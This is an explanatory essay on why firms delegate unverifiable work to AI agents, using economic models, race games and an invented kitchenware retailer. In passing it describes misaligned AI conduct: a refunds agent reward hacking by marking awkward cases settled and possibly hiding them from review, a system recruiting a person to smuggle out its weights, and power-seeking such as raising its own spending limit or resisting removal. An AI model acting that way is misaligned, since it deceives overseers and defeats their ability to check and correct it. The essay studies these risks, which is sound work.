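# Economic pressure to delegate valuable tasks to AI systems, and what follows when those systems are misaligned

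## What does it mean to delegate a task to an AI system, and when is the delegation misaligned?

Misaligned delegation means handing work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reliably pursues something other than what its owners want, or what the people it affects want. The subject draws on economics, which has long studied why a firm gives a decision to someone it cannot fully watch, and on AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Companies earn money and save time by putting AI systems in charge of valuable tasks, and a worry common to both fields is that the money may come well before anyone can check that the systems do what people wanted. Experts disagree about how bad the result could be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes some who take human extinction seriously as a possible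 outcome. Others find such a catastrophe implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger.

### From advice to action

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) takes its definition of delegation from economics: one party, the principal, charges another, the agent, with fulfilling its goals. The principal can be a person or an organisation, and it gains when the agent has more skill, better information or more time. These advantages don't help much unless the agent also has discretion, since a buyer who must ring head office before each purchase saves head office little work. But discretion also allows the agent to do damage if it is pursuing goals other than the principal's.

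*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result.

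A firm can delegate a task by degrees. Engineers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, uses four stages: calculator, adviser, delegated agent and autonomous actor. In credit scoring the system is an adviser, recommending a decision for a person to approve, while in algorithmic trading people set the objective and the system decides. Korinek sees a rapid move from advisers to delegated agents.

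An invented example makes the steps easier to see. An online retailer sells kitchenware and gets 3,000 refund requests a week. At four minutes each they take 200 hours, the work of five full-time clerks. The managers are thinking of giving refunds to an AI agent, then pricing if that goes well, then the purchasing of stock. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role that remains for its user, and their five levels would look like this in the refunds department:

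| Level | Role of the person | Refunds at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles each request and asks the system for help, such as a summary of the order history |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and system share the queue, and the clerk can take over any case |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and asks the clerk about preferences, such as how generous to be with late returns |
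| 4 | Approver | The system decides, and stops for a signature only on consequential cases, say refunds above £200 |
| 5 | Observer | The system decides and pays; the clerk can read the log and switch the system off |

The scale runs broadly from advice, through action with approval, to action without approval. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve its actions before they take effect. The retailer has a human in the loop for every refund if a clerk must press "pay" each time. At level 4, only large refunds need a person's approval. Full delegation begins when the system has authority to decide and act without a person approving each step.

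Feng and colleagues insist that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very able agent can consult its user at every turn, and a weak one can run unattended on simple work. If that is right, nothing in the technology forces the retailer up the scale. Its managers choose to go up, and so commercial pressure on managers matters. The official level can also flatter the arrangement. Should the retailer keep one clerk out of five to approve everything, that clerk has 48 seconds per request over an eight-hour day, and may soon be an observer in all but name. (Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and treat it as an open problem, partly because a misaligned agent could exploit it to get risky actions through.)

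Tomašev and colleagues list about a dozen properties that bear on whether to delegate a task. Two matter most here: how hard it is to check that the outcome is what was wanted, and whether anyone can undo it. A person can check a refund decision in a minute or two with the order and a photograph, and if the retailer wrongly refuses a customer today, it can still pay them next week. Prices are harder to check, because to know whether £24 was right for a pan, the managers would need to know how many they would have sold at £27. If they buy 8,000 casserole dishes by mistake, they may not find out for months, and by then the dishes are in the warehouse.

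### Misalignment, incompetence, misuse and bad goals

Economists usually attribute an agent's misbehavior to the agent's own interests. Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the resulting agency costs as what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still chooses differently from the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their work to AI. Software has no interest in leisure or a bigger office, but the paper finds two gaps that still create agency costs. Nobody can write out an objective completely, and the agent follows the written version. The agent also acts on material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page.

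The paper illustrates the first gap with an agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. The same could easily happen at the retailer. Its managers want valid claims paid and invalid ones refused. They can't measure that directly, so they track cases closed per hour as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. If the agent raises that figure week after week by marking awkward cases as settled, it is misaligned, because it reliably pursues something other than what its principal wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in this way on the measure used in its training or evaluation without doing the task as intended.

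A system that does a task badly is not necessarily misaligned. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that presented OpenAI's programming model Codex, offers an informal test. A system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want from it but "chooses" not to do it (the quotation marks are the paper's). If it lacks the ability, it is incompetent. Codex could count as misaligned by this test. Its training rewarded code that resembled the examples it had seen, so when a user's code contained subtle mistakes, it might continue with plausible but wrong code even where it could have done better. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws the same distinction by asking whether the problem comes from the system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is not misaligned in this sense,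 because its objectives are not at fault. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

A refunds agent that mistakes a cracked dish for an intact one is incompetent. One that identifies the crack correctly but closes the case anyway, because closing cases raises its score, is misaligned. The customer cannot tell the two apart, and perhaps the managers cannot either without further tests, such as giving the agent the same photographs when nothing depends on speed. Carlsmith doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw, but it affects which remedies work. Better image recognition would fix the first agent but not the second, and greater skill could even help the second close cases in ways that no one questions. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue more generally, in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing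 Technical Priorities*, that work that reduces harm from incompetence can increase harm from what they call misdirected competence.

Sometimes the fault lies with a person. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. At the retailer, a warehouse worker with a stolen login might tell the agent to send refunds to friends. The agent is following instructions, so the obvious remedy is tighter access controls. Shah and colleagues warn that such categories overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

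A firm may also choose a harmful goal on purpose. Suppose its managers notice that most customers who are refused once never write again, so they instruct the agent to refuse every first request. The agent already obeys perfectly, so better training would only make it obey more smoothly. Consumer regulators and courts are the ones with the means to fix the problem.

A system that faithfully serves its operator can harm others without anyone intending it. Suppose the purchasing agent learns to cancel orders at short notice whenever its sales forecast dips. The contracts allow this, the retailer saves money and its managers are pleased, but the small potteries that supply it are left with unsold stock. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Korinek and Balwit separate direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment,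 in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. Engineering can improve direct alignment, but social alignment is mostly a matter of conflicting interests, for which they look to norms, laws and markets.

The same output can be a success or a failure depending on the principal, so a claim that a system is aligned should specify with whom. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer who wants to avoid racial bias removes race from the data behind a tool for screening job applicants, but the tool picks the bias up again from names and addresses. They count that as a failure of direct alignment. In Korinek's later version, the operator wants only efficient screening, and an equally biased tool counts as a direct success and a social failure. The word "aligned" also has several uses. Jha and colleagues find researchers applying it to systems that do their tasks dependably, systems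 that do not worsen social ills, and systems that will not try to take over. On the first of these uses, plain incompetence counts as misalignment, which would blur a distinction between the two that a firm needs when deciding whether to delegate.

### The argument as a chain

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), began with checkers programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He argued that such machines act so fast that human criticism can arrive too late, as when a driver reacts after the car has hit the wall, though he did not claim they were cleverer than people. If people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed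 for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The bankruptcy requires both a wrong goal and a failure to intervene in time, since an owner who could see the stock and stop the line in the first week would have lost little.

Wiener said less about why anyone would put such machines in charge. Later writers pointed to market pressure. Gwern Branwen, an essayist whom Carlsmith quotes, wrote in 2018 that autonomous agents are what "we and the free market" want, since people would rather reach their destination than get good advice about the route. Branwen allowed that regulation and the fear of correlated failure (many systems failing at once because they share a model, data or a trigger) might slow adoption, but expected the pressure to remain. Paul Christiano, in his 2019 scenarios of gradual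 failure, and Carlsmith, in his argument about incentives, developed the idea further.

Put together, the modern argument is a chain of five claims:

1. Capable AI agents are worth money to the firms that use them.
2. Firms deploy them before they can verify that they do what was wanted.
3. Some of the agents they deploy are misaligned.
4. The faults spread beyond the task or the firm where they began.
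5. The faults, or the delegation itself, are hard to reverse.

Each of these claims can be false while the others hold. Agents might be worth little more than good advisers if correcting their mistakes uses up the savings. Firms might wait, because checking is cheap or because customers and courts punish firms that don't. The retailer's agent might do its job, with only the scattered errors that any clerk makes. If it is misaligned, the damage might be limited to one refunds desk, though it is more likely to spread if hundreds of shops rent the same model. And the retailer might rehire its clerks within a month, unless they have left the trade and nobody remembers how to do the work.

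Power-seeking would make the last claim much more serious. It means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. Carlsmith imagines a system running an electrical grid that in certain storms sends electricity to only one of two towns. This is misaligned and harmful, but the system would be seeking power only if it did something like hack into extra computers or resist its own removal. A purchasing agent that found ways to raise its own spending limit would be a small commercial example of power-seeking. At the extreme, power-seeking could lead to disempowerment, in which people lose the practical ability to steer the institutions they depend on.

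Carlsmith's case for existential risk has the same form. It has six premises, each conditional on those before it, so their probabilities multiply. Five claims that are each 80% likely, given the earlier ones, have only about a 33% chance of all being true. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied the premises' probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 revised this to more than 10%. These are one person's rough judgements, and Carlsmith calls the original figure highly unstable.

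Multiplying makes sense for a single final catastrophe. It is less useful for smaller harms, which can happen even if the fifth claim is false. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, without any AI system gaining control in their place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases where getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. A retailer stuck for a season with the wrong stock has lost control by the first definition but not by the second, so evidence that people are losing control in the first sense is only weak evidence that they will lose it in the second.

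The claims are also connected. Carlsmith points out that a system that doesn't behave as its designers intend is often less useful to them, so visible misalignment will tend to reduce the system's value and keep it out of service. If the refunds agent angers many customers, the retailer will quickly withdraw it. But a purchasing agent that slightly but consistently favours the wrong suppliers could look profitable for a year.

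## Why would a firm hand over work that it cannot check?

The simplest reason is that people are slow and expensive. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since expanded) starts from this point. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could stay in "tool mode". In Karnofsky's description, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then shows its answer for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps does with a route, while the agent carries the action out. Branwen thinks a firm that used only tools would lose a great deal, though it could keep most of the benefit if calculating and acting were as separable as Karnofsky describes.

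### The price of a person at every step

Human checking slows work down, which is one reason a firm might give it up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the time taken by the other steps in a process limits the gain from speeding up one step. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the time that each decision takes, a better algorithm can at most double the pace. The person's share of the time also grows as the software gets faster. Suppose software needs nine minutes to work out an answer and a manager needs one minute to approve it. The manager accounts for a tenth of the total time. If the software's time falls to one second, the manager's minute accounts for 98% of the total. At that point, Branwen argues, it can be worth replacing the person with a system that is worse in many respects but much cheaper or faster.

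Human overseers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players compete with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the players mostly picked among its suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Overseers who rarely need to intervene lose the skill to do so, like drivers who follow their satnav, and may end up approving everything. A firm that notices this has little reason to keep paying them.

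The examples of high-frequency trading and chess suit the argument, perhaps too well. Milliseconds matter in trading, but a customer can wait until morning for a refund, so at the kitchenware retailer the clerk's wage matters more than the clerk's speed. A chess game ends within hours with a clear winner, so players could discover that people were adding more errors than they removed. A retailer that lets an agent set prices gets no such clear result, so it might remove its human buyers because of the analogy with chess and never learn whether they had been helping.

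Branwen's second argument is that agents also think better. A system that can act can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what experiment to run next, much as a medical trial that can stop early often needs fewer patients than one of fixed size. A short proof shows that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and merely report. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which Branwen concedes takes enough data. It also assumes that the agent is scored on what the firm wants. If the score is only a proxy for that, the extra freedom helps the agent raise the proxy.

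In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that people use an agent only for its results. They will use one that makes better decisions than they would, but also one whose decisions are as good or somewhat worse if it saves them a lot of money and effort. So a firm can sensibly delegate to an agent that it knows is worse than its own staff. Shahidi and colleagues add that cheap agents make some tasks worth doing for the first time. The retailer might have its agent ask forty potteries for a quote every Monday, which no clerk ever had time to do. Because the task would be new to the firm, nobody there would know what a good job looked like or have time set aside to check it.

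### Would firms want systems that plan?

The agents in these arguments could be quite simple, but Carlsmith considers a more worrying kind of system, with three properties. It outperforms the best people at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or business strategy. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents fairly accurately what it could do with more power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if somebody tried to switch it off.

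Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build such systems, and puts most weight on the first, their usefulness. Selling a new product or running an experiment requires choosing actions for their likely results, often with little room for trial and error, and planning is a general way to do that. A system pursuing business goals among people also needs to understand who can do what. Second, given the available techniques, the most efficient way to automate many tasks may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each, even if a particular task needs no planner. Third, planning and awareness may appear as by-products as systems become more sophisticated. Developers could train a system to predict text and get internal planning that they never intended and perhaps cannot detect.

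For the last two reasons, firms might end up with AI systems that have a property none of them asked for. Carlsmith illustrates this use of "incentive" with tables. If people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the retailer might buy a strategically aware purchasing agent because that is what suppliers sell.

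Carlsmith also lists five considerations on the other side. Many tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, do not seem to need planning, and specialised systems may get by with less of it. Most AI systems in 2021 lacked either planning or strategic awareness, which might indicate what the economy needs. The dangers of systems with both might deter developers, as might the possibility that these systems deserve moral concern for their own sake. The evidence from 2021 is weaker now. By September 2025, Shahidi and colleagues were describing "Deep Research" agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that search the web, evaluate what they find and keep searching until they have a report. These agents pursue a course of action on their own, though that alone does not give them strategic awareness.

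Carlsmith estimates an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build these systems if they become feasible. The remaining 20% comes mainly from his suspicion that planning and awareness are less useful than they look. His impression is that predictions that a machine must do a task the way people do it have a poor record. A firm might also automate its chief executive's strategy work with several narrow systems, one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and another predicting whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical. None of them would be trying to raise earnings. Carlsmith acknowledges that together they would still amount to a planner, but the firm could more easily put a person in charge of one of the parts. That person would slow the process down, so the firm would again face pressure to automate that step.

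The 80% figure is about what kinds of system people will have reason to build and use, not whether they will check the systems' work. A retailer could buy the most capable planner on the market and still have an employee read every order before it goes out. Whether it does so depends largely on how much that review costs.

### Cheap to do, costly to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around this cost. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They line up all the tasks in an economy and give each one two prices. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what a firm pays for a person to check that the work is what it wanted:

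cost to verify = wage × delay ÷ experience

The delay is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Delay costs money even if the checker spends only an hour on the job, because someone has to be responsible for the outcome until it is known. Experts can often predict the outcome earlier, but they charge for this, and if their wages rise faster than their efficiency, checking costs more when a better expert does it.

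In the model, it pays to use an agent for a task if automation costs less than the human wage. Checking is affordable if it costs less than a budget, the most that anyone will pay for safety on that task. The two comparisons divide work into four zones, shown here with invented examples from the retailer:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone: matching product photographs to stock numbers | Runaway risk zone: setting prices for next season |
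| **A person is cheaper than the agent** | Human artisan zone: packing fragile orders by hand | Pure tacit zone: judging which young potter will be famous in ten years |

Computing power affects only one of the two comparisons. In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people is the wage multiplied by computing power, up to a maximum of 1. If that share is 30%, doubling the computing power takes it to 60%. The cost to verify has no computing power in it, only people's time and experience and the wait for results. So tasks keep moving from the bottom row of the table to the top, and the ones that were hard to check are still hard to check when they get there. (A second AI system could do the checking for less, but it might have the same blind spots as the first.)

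To measure the damage, Catalini and colleagues define what they call the "Trojan Horse" externality, work that passes its tests and meets its targets while failing the purpose behind them:

X = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, their alignment is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people can afford to verify 0.6 of that work. Then the leak, X, is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 hours. Either perfect alignment or complete verification would reduce it to zero.

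The paper uses "verifiable share" in two senses, first as a share of all tasks in the economy and later as a share of the work that agents do. If agents do half of all tasks and people can check 60% of those, the share is 0.3 in the first sense and 0.6 in the second. The second sense is the correct one for the leak formula, and it is the one Catalini and colleagues specify. Using 0.3 instead would raise the leak from 40 hours to 70. The formula also assumes that checked and unchecked work are equally aligned. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to drift furthest where nobody can correct them, and if that is right, 40 hours is too low. If all the misaligned work were unchecked, the leak would be 100 hours.

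Most of the model's content is in its assumptions, so the proofs are short. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that human effort restores alignment and that the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify reduces it. They derive four results. First, agents' share of tasks approaches 1 as computing power grows, while the share that people can verify stays limited by human experience. Second, the verifiable share shrinks if automation removes the junior work through which people gain experience. Third, alignment settles at a level that depends on the balance between human effort and the gap. Fourth, a larger checking budget, more practice for people or faster feedback enlarges the verifiable share or leaves it unchanged.

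Catalini and colleagues' most important claim for a single firm is that it will rationally leave work unchecked when its own expected loss from a failure is smaller than the cost of checking, even if other people stand to lose far more. They argue this in words rather than deriving it from their model. The claim is plausible, but the model takes the budget for checking as given, so it cannot show how a firm would set it. Their description of the market so far suggests that buyers are somewhat cautious. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. That pattern would be a little surprising if buyers did not care about checking, though these products may just have been the easiest to build.

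Sometimes employees make the choice instead of the firm. The paper cites Ethan Mollick's work on "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to raise their measured output and hide it from their managers. Because these managers don't know about the AI, they cannot budget for checking its work.

### Three ways to run a refunds desk

Invented figures for the retailer's refunds can illustrate how a firm would set its checking budget. A clerk costs $6.00 a case, and the agent costs $0.30. Having a person check the agent's decision costs another $4.00, because the checker must also read the order history and the customer's messages.

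When nobody checks its work, the agent handles 1 case in 500 badly. For instance, a customer reports that the lid of a pressure cooker came loose, and the agent marks the complaint as settled instead of passing it on. Each bad case costs the firm 400 on average and other people 2,500. To keep the sums simple, assume that clerks and checked agents never make errors of this kind. Averaged over all cases, the errors add 0.80 per case to the firm's costs and 5.00 per case to everyone else's.

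| Arrangement | Cost to the firm, per case | Cost to society, per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Agent, every decision checked | 0.30 + 4.00 = 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Agent, unchecked | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 | 0.30 + 0.80 + 5.00 = 6.10 |

The unchecked agent is the firm's cheapest option but the most expensive one for society, more expensive even than going back to clerks. With 3,000 requests a week, dropping the checks saves the retailer 9,600 dollars a week and costs other people 15,000. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is careless. The unchecked agent would still be the profitable choice if the managers knew every figure in the table, including the number of bad cases.

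The model of Catalini and colleagues leaves the budget for checking open, but it can be calculated from the same figures. Checking a case saves an expected 0.80 for the firm and 5.80 for society as a whole. The firm should therefore spend at most 0.80 on a check, but a check costs 4.00. This puts refunds in the runaway risk zone when judged by the firm's savings, and in the safe zone when judged by society's.

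Now change only the error rate. The checked agent costs 4.30 in every row:

| Bad cases | Unchecked: cost to the firm | Unchecked: cost to society | Cheapest for the firm | Cheapest for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 3.20 | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| 1 in 500 | 1.10 | 6.10 | Unchecked | Checked |
| 1 in 50 | 8.30 | 58.30 | Checked | Checked |

The conflict arises only when between 1 in 725 and 1 in 100 cases go badly. Below that range, checking every case costs more than it saves, even counting everyone's losses. Above it, the firm will pay for checks to protect itself. Carlsmith's point about visible misalignment likewise suggests that the owner of an agent that fails often will deal with it. The incentive to ignore failures is strongest when they are uncommon and other people bear most of the losses.

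A firm must also find out which row of the table it is in. If the true rate is 1 in 500, a trial of 500 checked cases has a 37% chance of turning up no bad cases. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the retailer would have to check about 1,500 cases, at a cost of 6,000 dollars. For refunds, that is half a week's work and probably worth the money. But if the retailer places forty large stock orders a year, it would need more than 37 years to get the same assurance about its purchasing agent, and by then the agent, the suppliers and customers' tastes would all have changed.

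The retailer could also check only some cases. Suppose it could pick out the riskiest tenth, such as those that mention an injury, and that all the bad cases fell within that tenth. Checking only those would cost 0.40 a case, averaged over all cases. Adding the agent's 0.30 brings the total to 0.70, with no losses to anyone, which is better for both the firm and society than any of the three arrangements. But something other than the agent has to pick the cases, because an agent whose score rises when it closes awkward cases may well leave them off the list.

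Shahidi and colleagues describe a milder, real-life example of individually sensible choices that do harm in total. Sending a job application now takes very little effort, so applicants send more of them, and many firms report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Each applicant saves effort, but employers have more applications to read. The refund figures also leave out the effect of a rival dropping its own checks, which could push the retailer to cut its checks further than its own calculations would.

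### What restraint would cost a whole economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how much firms and governments would give up by keeping AI in a purely assistive role. It compares two stylised economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but never replaces anyone. In Agent World, AI can do the work of employees and researchers without supervision, and investment in computing power creates more agents. Labour in Agent World includes both people and agents, with each agent counting as between one and ten workers. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of both economies, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

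Growth averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045 the Agent World economy is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a small number of simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. The median growth rate in Agent World is 4.6%, which over twenty years gives an economy only about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's. In about 2% of simulations Tool World does better, because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

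Sytsma then calculates how large the benefits of restraint that the model leaves out, such as safety or stability, would have to be to make up for the lost output. Through 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 times the gross domestic product (GDP) of 2025, for a planner who strongly dislikes risk, and 2.8 times, for one who hardly minds it. Sytsma considers the lower figure a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction. Including the years after 2045 raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

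Delay is also costly. In the median simulation, enabling agents to start multiplying themselves a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or roughly 5% for each month. If the model is anywhere near right, anyone who proposes a few more months of testing has to justify a loss on that scale.

There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Sytsma defines Tool World so that the human population limits its growth, then removes the limit in Agent World by making agents perfect substitutes for people, so a large gap between the two was always likely. The result depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support, which Sytsma lists among the "highly speculative" quantities and varies by a factor of 1,000. The model leaves out transition costs, such as a period of mass unemployment, and firms' choices about whether to check their agents. Its gains are for the economy as a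 whole, so they are weak evidence of what any one company would earn by delegating.

The most important assumption here is that alignment is already solved, so every agent in Agent World does what people want. In the formula for the leak, alignment is 1, and X is zero however little anyone checks. Sytsma acknowledges this and presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits. The results give a rough idea of how much money is at stake if delegation works, which helps to explain the pressure to try it. They cannot show that an economy full of unchecked agents would collect that money, because the model leaves out the failures that checking is meant to catch.

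## Does competition push delegation too far, or punish it?

The retailer in the refunds example profited from dropping its checks because most of the losses from a bad case fell on other people, and it would have done so even without competitors. A competitor makes caution more expensive, because it can undercut a firm that spends money on checking. But it also gives customers somewhere else to go when an agent lets them down, so a careless firm loses more business.

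### Two retailers and a price cut

Suppose two online retailers sell similar kitchenware, and each must decide whether to pay people to check its AI agents' work. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with the first retailer's profit listed first.

| | Second retailer checks | Second retailer skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| **First retailer checks** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **First retailer skips checks** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

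A retailer that skips checks while its rival pays for them can cut prices and take the rival's customers. It earns 13 and the rival earns 3. If both skip, neither gains on the other, and their agents' mistakes put some people off shopping online, so each earns 6. Each retailer therefore earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if the rival checks, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival skips. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both retailers skip and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both checked.

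More trust would not help them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out a general version of the game for AI companies, in which p is the probability that a company assigns to its rival's being careful. With the retailers' figures:

value of checking = 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

value of skipping = 13p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 7p

Skipping the check earns a retailer 3 more than checking, whatever the chance p that its rival checks. But suppose that customers desert a careless retailer when its rival is careful, so that the careless one earns 9 instead of 13. Skipping then earns 6 + 3p on average, and checking is better once p is above 0.75. Trust now matters a great deal, because two retailers will both check if they expect care from each other and both skip if they don't. Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four things that favour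 cooperation, one for each payoff: a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse result when everyone is careless.

Real retailers also compete year after year. Under the original figures, if each retailer checks until the other skips, and then skips every year after that, the first to skip gets 13 that year and 6 a year afterwards, instead of 10 every year. Checking is worth it as long as a dollar next year is worth at least 43 cents today, which is true for almost any firm that expects to stay in business. But the threat works only if each retailer can tell whether the other has stopped checking, and an outsider cannot easily see how many of an agent's decisions a person has read.

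The lost profit is not in itself a loss to society. As Askell and colleagues note, a price war has the same structure, and it benefits customers. Some of the profit the two retailers lose may reach shoppers as lower pan prices. The harm comes from the problems that the missing checks would have caught, especially when those problems hurt people who never bought anything.

### A race with one winner

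In the retailers' game, both firms stay in business. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a harsher contest in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everybody gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

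The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives

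s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is 1 or more. More rivals mean less safety, because a team that seldom expects to win has little to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
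|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, knowledge makes the race more dangerous or leaves the danger about the same. A team that discovers it is weak will take more risk to catch up. When every team knows everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were any safer, the second team could profitably overtake it by taking more risk. The danger is therefore greatest when the leader is only slightly ahead.

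The results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than skipping precautions (μ = 10), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams skip precautions in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When enmity and μ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. In the model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know no capabilities at all, including their own. Reducing enmity always helps. For five teams that know nothing, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

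All this assumes a finish line, a prize for being first that outweighs everything else, and a direct trade-off between precautions and speed. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Kitchenware retailers have no finish line, and even for AI developers the size of the prize is uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that a late entrant can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of arriving first. They also suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race in which firms compete to stay ahead. Firms would still feel pressure to hurry in such a race, particularly if they were close rivals, but a firm that cut corners would still have to answer to its customers afterwards.

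### Reasonable people and dangerous systems

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that ordinary motives are enough to drive a race to build dangerous systems, even without reckless people. In one of her examples, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that such systems are gradually disempowering humanity and cares about it, but one more case adds very little to the problem and $9,900 is a lot of money. In another, the head of a project thinks there is a 1% chance that the new model is the one that threatens humanity. This person values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as a career, so a 1% chance of losing that future weighs less than a tenth as much as the career does.

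Individually understandable decisions can add up to an alarming risk. If a hundred project leaders each took an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Restraint looks even more pointless to people who believe somebody else will go ahead anyway, so they might deploy a system they would never deploy if the decision were theirs alone.

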